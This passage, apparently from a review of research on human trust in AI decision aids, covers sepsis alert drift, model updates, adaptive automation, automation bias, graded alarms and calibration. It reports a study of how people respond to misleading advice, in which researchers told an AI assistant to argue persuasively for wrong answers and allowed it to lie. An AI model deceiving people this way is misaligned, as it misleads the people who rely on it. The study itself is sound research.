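In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined how the pandemic affected alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, aligned the data to each hospital's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6.

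| Time relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of alerts a day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. The cancellations alone cannot explain the rise, because even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were there, such as the arrival of people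 with COVID-19, or in how the model scored them.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported receiving too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the nurses' trust or the model's accuracy, so the surge in alerts does not prove that the model had become worse. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so an alert about one could be correct but still of little use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral.

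The share of patients with an alert was an earlier sign of trouble than the number of alerts. It had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months and reached 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, when the number of alerts was only 9% higher than before the pandemic. A hospital that monitored this share could have started checking the model before its nurses complained. It would also have had to check whether the extra alerts were correct, since more patients might really have sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals need a way to anticipate high alert volumes, because even well-resourced ones can respond to only so many alerts.

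Drift can also leave operators trusting an aid too much. Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and two nurses then see it judge 50 more cases, 30 of them correctly. Both nurses started with trust of 0.90, but one had long experience of the aid (*a* = 90, *b* = 10) and the other had little (*a* = 9, *b* = 1). In the running-count model with equal weights, the experienced nurse's trust falls only to 0.80, while the other's falls to 0.65, closer to the aid's new accuracy. Long experience therefore slows the adjustment after a change unless operators give more weight to recent cases.

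### Updates that break what operators have learned

Retraining a model can correct drift, but it can also make what operators know about its errors out of date. Suppose an aid judges 100 cases and gets 80 right. An operator has learned which 20 it gets wrong, so she judges those herself and accepts its answer on the rest. After an update, the aid gets 85 right. The update corrected ten of the old errors but introduced five new ones among the cases where she had learned to trust it.

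If she doesn't know about the change, she will accept all five new errors. She will also keep judging the 20 old problem cases herself, although the aid now gets ten of them right. If she always judges correctly, the team's errors rise from zero to five even though the aid has improved.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this problem with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, or they could choose "compute" to get a perfect answer but no reward. The table applies these payments to the 100 cases above. In the last column, the updated aid is still right 85 times but makes no new errors.

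| Operator | Before the update | After, with 5 new errors | After, with no new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Knows only the old errors | $3.20 | $2.20 | $3.20 |
| Knows the current errors | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The update with new errors helps an operator who accepts every recommendation, but it costs an operator who had learned the aid's old weaknesses nearly a third of her earnings. She benefits from the update only after she learns the new pattern of errors.

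In the experiment, each worker judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and after 75 objects an update raised this to 85% for some workers. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about all blue squares. One group received an update that narrowed the pattern, for example to small blue squares, without adding new errors, and their scores improved. Another group received an update that introduced new errors, and they scored lower than they would have with the less accurate original. Their performance later stabilised as they learned the new pattern.

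Bansal and colleagues measured scores, not trust, so the workers may have lost money because they kept trusting Marvin in the wrong cases, stopped trusting it in the right ones, or both. The workers got feedback after every decision, whereas a nurse often learns late, or never, whether an alert was true, so she could take much longer to adjust.

To measure the problem, the researchers define a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

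compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

In the example with five new errors, compatibility is 75/80, or 94%. Real updates can score much lower. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, as a hospital might when it collects more data. For one type of model predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can rise even when many yes-or-no answers change from right to wrong.

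Developers can reduce new errors by changing how they train the updated model. Training normally penalises every error according to the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues added a further penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. In their tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this method to individual users, though the gains varied widely between them.

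This conflict also arises with aids that learn from corrections. If the oxygen alarm changed its limits every night, a nurse might find it more accurate on average but harder to predict. A hospital could instead collect corrections, test them together and tell staff which patients the update will affect. The alarm would repeat some known errors until each update, but nurses would know when its behaviour would change.

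### Shifting work according to workload

Adaptive automation does more or less of the work depending on how busy the operator is. A ward system might send the nurse every alert when the ward is quiet and hold back minor ones during a resuscitation. In the earlier queueing example, cutting the number of alerts from 27 an hour to 15 would reduce the average wait from 18 minutes to two. The benefit depends on whether the 12 withheld alerts could wait.

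The system needs a trigger, a sign that the operator has too much or too little to do. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes earlier systems that used brain activity, heart rate or the number of operator mistakes. Combinations of body measurements have estimated workload with over 90% accuracy in laboratories, but they require sensors that operators may be unable or unwilling to wear at work. Mistakes are easier to measure, but the operator may already be overloaded by the time they appear. Other researchers estimate drivers' workload from traffic and road conditions, which requires no sensors on the driver.

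Conklin and colleagues propose to do the same on a submarine, where a technician with other urgent duties monitors cyber alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Their design would rate the technician's workload as high if, for example, the submarine was tracking more than 15 nearby contacts or had changed course or speed at least three times in an hour. It would separately estimate the risk of a cyberattack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside. High workload would raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts, while a high risk of attack would lower it.

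Depending on the alert, the software could handle it alone, ask the technician to check one step of its reasoning, ask for a full review or, if the submarine had a connection, send the case to experts on shore. The design is still a proposal based on what the researchers call a hypothesis, that conditions on the submarine predict how well people review alerts. They have not measured whether the design would improve trust.

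Ships supervised from shore raise similar problems. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and proposes an interface that would adapt what it explains, and when, to the ship's situation, the operator's workload and measures of trust. In a crowded channel, for instance, it might show only the collision risk and the recommended turn, and leave the full reasoning for later.

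The review supports giving operators better explanations, but it does not show that adaptive explanations improve trust. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. They cite criticism that much of the guidance on trust is based on opinion rather than experiments, and their own framework has not yet been tested experimentally.

Adaptive automation also creates more handovers, which the review identifies as one of the points where unsafe human actions are most likely. An operator who has been watching passively may need time to understand the situation before she can take control. If a system took work from her when her estimated workload rose above 70% and returned it when the estimate fell below 70%, small fluctuations around that level could cause repeated handovers. Separate limits, such as taking work away above 80% and returning it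 below 60%, would prevent many of them.

On the submarine, the technician may get used to the software handling alerts and start approving its decisions without checking them. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose recording every alert the software handles alone and regularly requiring the technician to review a sample. These reviews would take up some of the time the system saves, but they would give the technician a chance to notice if the software was hiding real attacks.

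## Why falling trust does not always change behaviour

Operators may keep following an aid after losing trust in it, or ignore one they say they trust. The 21 British signallers' trust in automatic route setting was neutral, yet only one chose to work without it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one of two possible answers. After each conversation, the students answered the question and learned whether they were right. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. On the fifth, it still persuaded 61% of them to switch from their own answer to the one it argued for. Afterwards, the group rated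 how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

Most students who had just seen the assistant fail on all four earlier questions still took its advice on the fifth. Its record did matter, because the assistant persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right. Students also felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

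### How closely trust and dependence are linked

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research that measured both. On average, the correlation across people was low, so those who trusted an aid more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made an aid more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

Some recent studies found a stronger link between trust and behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which would mean that trust accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. Some participants also said they checked the system's claims because they distrusted it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people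 followed its advice, and the effect was about half as large as in the first study.

A correlation across people does not show what happens when one person's trust falls. A trusting nurse and a sceptical one might answer the same number of alerts, even if each would answer fewer when her own trust fell. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) therefore measured the same people several times. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they did four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. After each trial, the aviators filled in Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire.

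The aviators' trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation, and they used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. However, the trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability. A study of this size could also easily miss a correlation of 0.425, because with 17 people a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

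In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) concluded that reductions in reported trust do not consistently lead to matching changes in dependence on AI. They reviewed six studies, which they found by searching Web of Science in November 2025 for experiments and surveys on trust in AI decision support that involved risk or conflicting information.

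The review offers little support for this conclusion. Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that study dependence fell less than trust. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected stated trust more than dependence. The other four did not measure how people's behaviour changed. Falls in trust and dependence are also hard to compare when trust is measured in points on a rating scale and dependence in recommendations followed. The conclusion agrees with Patton and Wickens, whose review is better evidence for it.

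People can also trust a source but rarely use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students in think-aloud sessions and interviews were sceptical of AI but relied on it heavily, while they trusted human experts but relied on them little. The study attributes this partly to social barriers that make it harder to turn to a person.

### Why a doubtful operator may still follow the aid

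Some of the gap between trust and behaviour is rational. In the earlier example, where reaching a patient in time was worth 20 wasted trips, a nurse should answer any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being true. If her trust fell from 60% to 15%, she should still answer every alert, but if it then fell to 4%, she should stop. A hospital that watched only her response rate would see no change until she stopped responding.

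Checking also takes time. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation gives an operator 20 minutes of extra work, and that a check takes three minutes and always finds the error. She saves time on average by accepting recommendations unchecked as long as fewer than 15% are wrong. If the check took eight minutes, that threshold would be 40%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

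Sometimes the operator has nothing to check the advice against. In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the right answers. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of its group on the last question, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%. Students rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but without the right answers they could not tell which advice was mistaken.

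Employers can require operators to use an aid or train them to defer to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US air-defence systems and argues that the Army's approach to its Patriot missiles favoured the system's output, while the Navy's approach to AEGIS favoured the crew's judgement. Where procedures favour the system, a crew member who loses trust in it may have little freedom to act differently.

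Fear of blame could have the same effect without any rule. A nurse who follows wrong advice can blame the software, but if she ignores a correct alert, her override is on record. Suppose she dreads the resulting inquiry as much as 79 wasted trips. Adding this to the benefit of 20 for the patient means she should answer any alert with at least a 1% chance of being correct, down from about 5%. The security analysts who reported almost anything suspicious for fear of fines responded to a similar incentive, though how strongly it affects nurses is unclear.

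Organisations sometimes side with software against their own people. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

An aid can also change how the operator sees the case. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues compared the effect of conversations with that of a one-line message that only named an answer. Among students who got no feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% through conversation but only 16% with the one-line message. The assistant gave the same wrong answer in both cases, but in conversation it also gave students reasons to believe it. The researchers had told this assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie,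 so an ordinary aid would probably have less influence.

### Self-confidence against trust

Lee and Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments, proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job themselves, and take manual control when their self-confidence is higher. If two operators' trust in an aid falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the one whose self-confidence is 0.8 should take over, while the one whose self-confidence is 0.6 should keep using it. A third operator, with self-confidence of 0.95, would have ignored the aid from the start even though she trusted it highly.

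This comparison could explain why so many students followed an assistant that had failed four times. Before the last conversation, their average confidence in their own answers was 21% on a scale where zero meant a pure guess, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. In the running-count model with equal weights, someone who starts with trust of 0.90 (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) still has trust of 0.64 after four failures, so the assistant would still have seemed slightly more likely to be right. In the third experiment, the last question was one that students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21% of those who had received feedback.

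In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) tested Lee and Moray's account in three experiments. In the first, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not increase their use of it, but it did not lower their self-confidence either, so the account would predict no change. In the other two experiments, people looked for hostile ships. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, and also depended on how heavy they felt their workload was.

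Workload therefore limits the account, since a busy operator may hand over a task she believes she does better. The account also assumes a free choice between two ways of doing the same job, but a nurse cannot watch eight patients' vital signs continuously by hand, however confident she is. Finally, the comparison predicts what people will choose without showing that they choose well. Most of the students who looked for camouflaged soldiers preferred to be paid for their own decisions rather than the detector's, although they knew the detector was far more accurate.

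### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

An experiment at Ohio State University suggests that operators often fail to recognise and discount an aid's wrong advice. In the study, reported in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they had no AI help, and in others they also saw a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

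The researchers chose cases where the AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to very misleading. Participants performed well if they were highly concerned about patients heading for an emergency and less concerned about the others. Compared with having no AI help, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% presumably means participants became more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

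Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the solid red bar showing the prediction outweighed the annotations even when they did not support the prediction.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Participants therefore had the information they needed to reject the misleading predictions without going to a bedside. Follow-up analyses suggested, however, that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, and that laziness does not explain the result. An operator cannot discount a wrong prediction if it has already changed how she reads the chart.

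Most participants were undergraduates, and the cases were exercises that could harm nobody. They also saw only ten cases, which gave them little chance to learn how often the aid was wrong. The experiment is strong evidence that a misleading prediction can override sound judgement, but it does not show how nurses would treat the same aid after a year of seeing its mistakes.

A hospital that looked only at the average result could easily miss the danger. Suppose that 90% of predictions brought a gain of 60% and the other 10% a loss of 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The average would be a gain of 43%, even though nurses did worse with the predictions than without them in one case out of ten.

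### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an aid less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means giving an aid's output too much weight compared with other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when an operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, when she follows wrong advice. Checking less is not always complacent, because an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases needs fewer checks than one that fails once in ten.

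People can become complacent about an aid even when they know it needs watching. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use.

Professionals are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

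| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that avoids this problem by comparing wrong advice with no advice. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate.

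*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong information. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit. The less experienced doctors who benefit from these lists may therefore also be the least able to tell when a list is wrong.

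### Ignoring the alerts and relying on the silence

The same operator can use an aid too little and too much. For example, at the rates measured in Michigan for Epic's first sepsis model, 1,000 hospital stays would include 70 with sepsis. The model would flag 180 stays, roughly 23 of them with sepsis, and give no alert for the other 820, about 47 of them with sepsis.

A nurse who answered these alerts would find about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it, and might start to ignore the alerts. Yet patients with an alert were nearly twice as likely as the average patient to have sepsis, which could justify checking a patient whom nobody was treating yet. Without an alert, the chance of sepsis was still just under 6%, compared with 7% overall. A nurse who skipped her own checks because no alert had come would be relying on very weak evidence that the patient did not have sepsis.

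She would have trouble discovering this because she sees each false alarm, while the missed cases are scattered among the 820 patients who triggered no alarm. The NPV of 94% also sounds reassuring, although it would have been 93% with no model. In some of the earlier experiments, false alarms also made people doubt the system when it gave no alarm, which would give the patients it missed some protection.

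A driver can trust one part of a car's system too little and another too much on the same trip. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot then failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. A single trust score could not have shown that he gave too little weight to the car's warnings and too much to its steering.

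### When more trust makes decisions worse

A hospital whose nurses distrust an aid may try to increase their trust through training or encouragement. Suppose the nurses judge whether each patient is deteriorating and are right 80% of the time on their own. When they disagree with the aid, they take its answer 20% of the time before this effort and 70% of the time afterwards. If their errors and the aid's are independent, their final accuracy changes as follows.

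| Accuracy of the aid | Nurses' accuracy before | Nurses' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 87% |
| 60% | 76% | 66% |

The campaign could raise trust scores by the same amount in both cases, so it would look like a success in a survey even where it made decisions worse. The nurses were right to distrust the poorer aid and would have done better still by ignoring it. Fike and colleagues likewise argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust instead of the highest possible trust.

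Low trust does not make a poor aid safe either. The participants at Ohio State followed misleading predictions that they did not recognise as wrong, and most of Jones's students took advice from an assistant they rated as unreliable. A hospital therefore cannot count on sceptical nurses to filter out a poor aid's mistakes. It has to improve the aid or stop showing the aid's output for the cases it gets wrong.

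## Showing operators when to trust the aid

A hospital that keeps an imperfect aid can try to help nurses tell its good advice from its bad. It might publish the aid's error rate, tell nurses how past alerts turned out, show the estimated probability that each alert is correct, explain the reasons for each alert, or let nurses practise on cases the aid got wrong. Any of these can raise trust, but they make trust better calibrated only if nurses then follow correct advice more often or incorrect advice less often.

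### Stating the error rate

An operator who already knows an aid's error rate does not have to learn it from the aid's failures, so the first false alarm should surprise her less. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 students who searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. A detector drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. Its two settings were equally accurate overall (83%) but made different errors. The table compares the settings on 100 images, half of which contained a mine.

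| | Lower false-alarm setting | Higher false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |

Every student used both settings. Before each one, the researchers told half the students whether the false-alarm rate was high or low and gave the percentage. Nobody got feedback on their answers during these trials, so the other half could judge the detector only from the images.

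The informed students trusted the detector somewhat more than the uninformed students did. They also used about the same standard for reporting a mine at both settings, which made sense because mines were equally common at both. The uninformed students reported mines more readily when the detector alerted more often. But knowing the rate did not make students significantly better at telling mines from other objects. After practice, students judged 84% of images correctly without the detector and 81% or 82% with it, so the information raised their trust in a detector that was not helping them.

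The wording may have contributed. Students heard that the detector would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but these were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all images were half as high. A student who expected 24 false alarms in 100 images and noticed far fewer had reason to think well of the detector.

Operators also learn little from a false-alarm rate about how likely an alert is to be correct, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). If only one image in 100 contained a mine, the lower setting's PPV would fall from 87% to about 6%, even with the same false-alarm rate. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies show people the PPV, which may be a better guide.

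People may not use an aid even when they know it is good. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. They were correct 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI did as well on this task as it had before, they would have scored far higher by accepting all of its answers.

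### Feedback on results

Feedback gives operators evidence about their own decisions as well as the aid's. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars in a picture. An aid recommended "Sort out" or "Pass" and was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest. Everyone practised with feedback, first alone and then with the aid. In the next 200 trials, only half of each group still learned after each decision whether they had been right.

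The table converts the students' detection scores into percentages of correct decisions, assuming the students favoured neither answer. The bottom row shows what a student could have achieved by giving the aid's advice the optimal weight, if her errors and the aid's were independent.

| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| With the aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
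| With the aid and feedback | 89% | 79% |
| Best possible combination | 92% | 84% |

Feedback made students follow the good aid more, and they became more accurate. With the poor aid, they did worse than they had alone, and feedback didn't help. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored the poor aid. The bottom row suggests that even the poor aid could have helped a little if students had used it only for close calls. Telling people they were wrong doesn't teach them to do that, because it doesn't show how much weight the aid's advice deserved.

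Feedback changed behaviour but had no significant effect on trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the good aid averaged 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without. The paper's abstract reports that feedback increased trust, but the results do not support this. A hospital that judged feedback by a trust survey would have missed the benefit.

The students gave a good aid too little weight and a poor one too much. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they follow some of its advice even when the aid is poor and contribute something themselves even when it is excellent. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. If it is correct, operators need a clearer division of work, such as letting a very accurate aid handle the cases where its confidence is high.

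On a ward, a patient's outcome may take hours to appear, and treatment can hide it. A monthly summary might be more practical than immediate feedback. For example, a nurse could learn that of the 40 alerts she dismissed, three were for patients who later deteriorated. Few experiments have tested such summaries, so it is unclear whether they would work as well.

### Alarms with more than two levels

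A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a reading just above its threshold as for one far above it. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, adds a second, higher threshold. Readings between the two thresholds trigger a yellow warning that something might be wrong, and readings above the higher one trigger a red alarm. The second threshold doesn't help the system detect more problems, but the red alarms have a higher PPV than the warnings. People may also forgive a false warning more easily, since it only indicated a possible problem.

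Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two designs with people who were also doing a second task. The yes-or-no alarm had a PPV of 43%, while the graded one had a PPV of 88% for alarms and 29% for warnings. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people responded to about 70% of the yes-or-no alarms. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. If people could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, these rates would give the following results for every 100 alerts, 43 of them true.

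| | Yes-or-no alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered | 70 | 47 |
| True alerts answered | 30 | 28 |
| False alerts answered | 40 | 20 |

By this estimate, the graded alarm halves the wasted responses but causes people to miss two more true alerts, because about half of the true alerts are only warnings and people ignore most warnings. This is a clear improvement if a miss does no more harm than a wasted response. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, as in the earlier example of the nurse, the graded alarm is slightly worse. The nurse should answer every alert with a PPV above about 5%, so she should not ignore warnings that are right 29% of the time.

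Wiczorek and Manzey found that people trusted the graded alarm more than the yes-or-no alarm and did better at both tasks with it. Some participants could also check alerts against the raw data. Checking improved their decisions with either alarm, but it hurt their work on the other task only with the yes-or-no alarm. Graded alarms therefore seem most useful to operators who can check alerts, because the colours help them decide which ones to check.

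Wiczorek and colleagues then tested a version with a further level between yellow and red. Their 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alert gave them five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, with no way to check. With the four-level system, they responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and one of 34 yellow ones. More levels led to fewer wrong decisions because students made fewer needless repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers.

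Since students treated yellow almost like green, a simpler alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. A later comparison, *Do we really need more stages?*, found that people using such an alarm missed fewer events than with any other system tested, including the graded ones, even though the alarm itself missed more. Similarly, as suggested earlier, a higher threshold for sepsis alerts could help more patients if nurses answered a larger share of the alerts.

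Graded labels can also worsen detection when the aid is accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students search X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for weapons and blades. Software labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", or in the graded version "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" or "Safe". The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. At 70% and 80%, the two formats did not differ significantly. At 90%, students with the graded labels had a detection score of 1.87, compared with about 2.8 for students with the simple labels and 2.56 for the software alone.

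This result is strange, because the students could have treated the four labels as two. Perhaps the hesitant labels, which appeared on only about 16% of bags, made students second-guess good advice. But each group had only six people, so one or two confused participants could have produced the difference. Zhou recruited 21 students, analysed 18 and explains only one of the three exclusions. The finding is too weak to rule out graded alarms, but it is a reason to test one before installing it.

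In interviews, students with the 70% software wanted more information and preferred the graded labels. Those with the 90% software were happy with a third format, which hid every bag the software classified as safe. They gave this format the highest trust ratings, although it would have hidden one in ten dangerous bags.

### Confidence in each case

Many AI systems can attach a confidence percentage to each answer. These percentages are statistically calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 are correct. If only 60 are correct, the system is overconfident. Developers can check calibration by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting the correct answers in each group. They can often correct overconfidence without retraining the model. If answers marked 90% were right only 70% of the time, the software can show 70% instead.

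To be useful, a risk percentage must be calibrated and must also tend to be higher for patients who develop sepsis than for those who don't. In a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis, software that gave every patient a 3% risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help staff tell which patients were more likely to develop it.

An aid that overstates its confidence can lead an operator to give up a better answer. Suppose a nurse is right 80% of the time about a certain kind of patient, and the software is right 70% of the time but displays 95% confidence. If she chooses the answer with the higher confidence whenever they disagree, her accuracy falls to 70%. If the software had displayed 70%, she would have kept her own answer.

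An operator also needs to know what level of risk calls for action. A security analyst could be wrong to ignore a 15% chance of an attack, even though it may sound low. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability, a label for uncertain cases and a recommendation based on how bad each kind of error is. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the threshold rule given earlier for sepsis alerts implies that the analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack.

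The test used a standard set of network records and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a random forest. The table shows the missed attacks and false alarms under each of three rules.

| Investigate if the probability is at least | Logistic regression: missed / false | Random forest: missed / false |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
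| 9%, calibrated | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that showing analysts misleading confidence scores would make them demand 70% certainty. Their paper presents the 70% rule as an effect of such scores, but the experiment can't show this because no analysts took part. With the random forest, the 70% rule even cost slightly less than the 50% rule, because it removed many false alarms and missed few additional attacks.

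The bottom row combines calibration with a much lower threshold, and the test does not separate their contributions to the large improvement. The label for uncertain cases added nothing because it told the simulated analyst to investigate anything between 45% and 55%, which the 9% rule already covered. The results mainly confirm that a low threshold works better when the cost formula penalizes misses heavily. Compared with the 50% rule, the 9% rule also produced 57% more false alarms with logistic regression and about 50% more with the random forest. The formula leaves out any effect these would have on analysts' later responses.

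In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 participants, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with suggestions from an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence was below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence score. A confidence score should have this effect, but the AI was probably less sure about harder images, which would slow people down anyway.

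The paper's abstract reports that high confidence scores substantially raised trust, led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy. The results do not support this well. The rise in trust was small and not significant. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high confidence, which the paper lists as significant, and 8.7 points lower with low confidence, which it lists as far from significant. This is odd because the two comparisons were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time, so the larger drop should be the more certain one. The two significance values may have been swapped. If so, people were less accurate when the AI's confidence was low, as one would expect on hard images, and the study did not show that high confidence reduced accuracy.

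### Explanations

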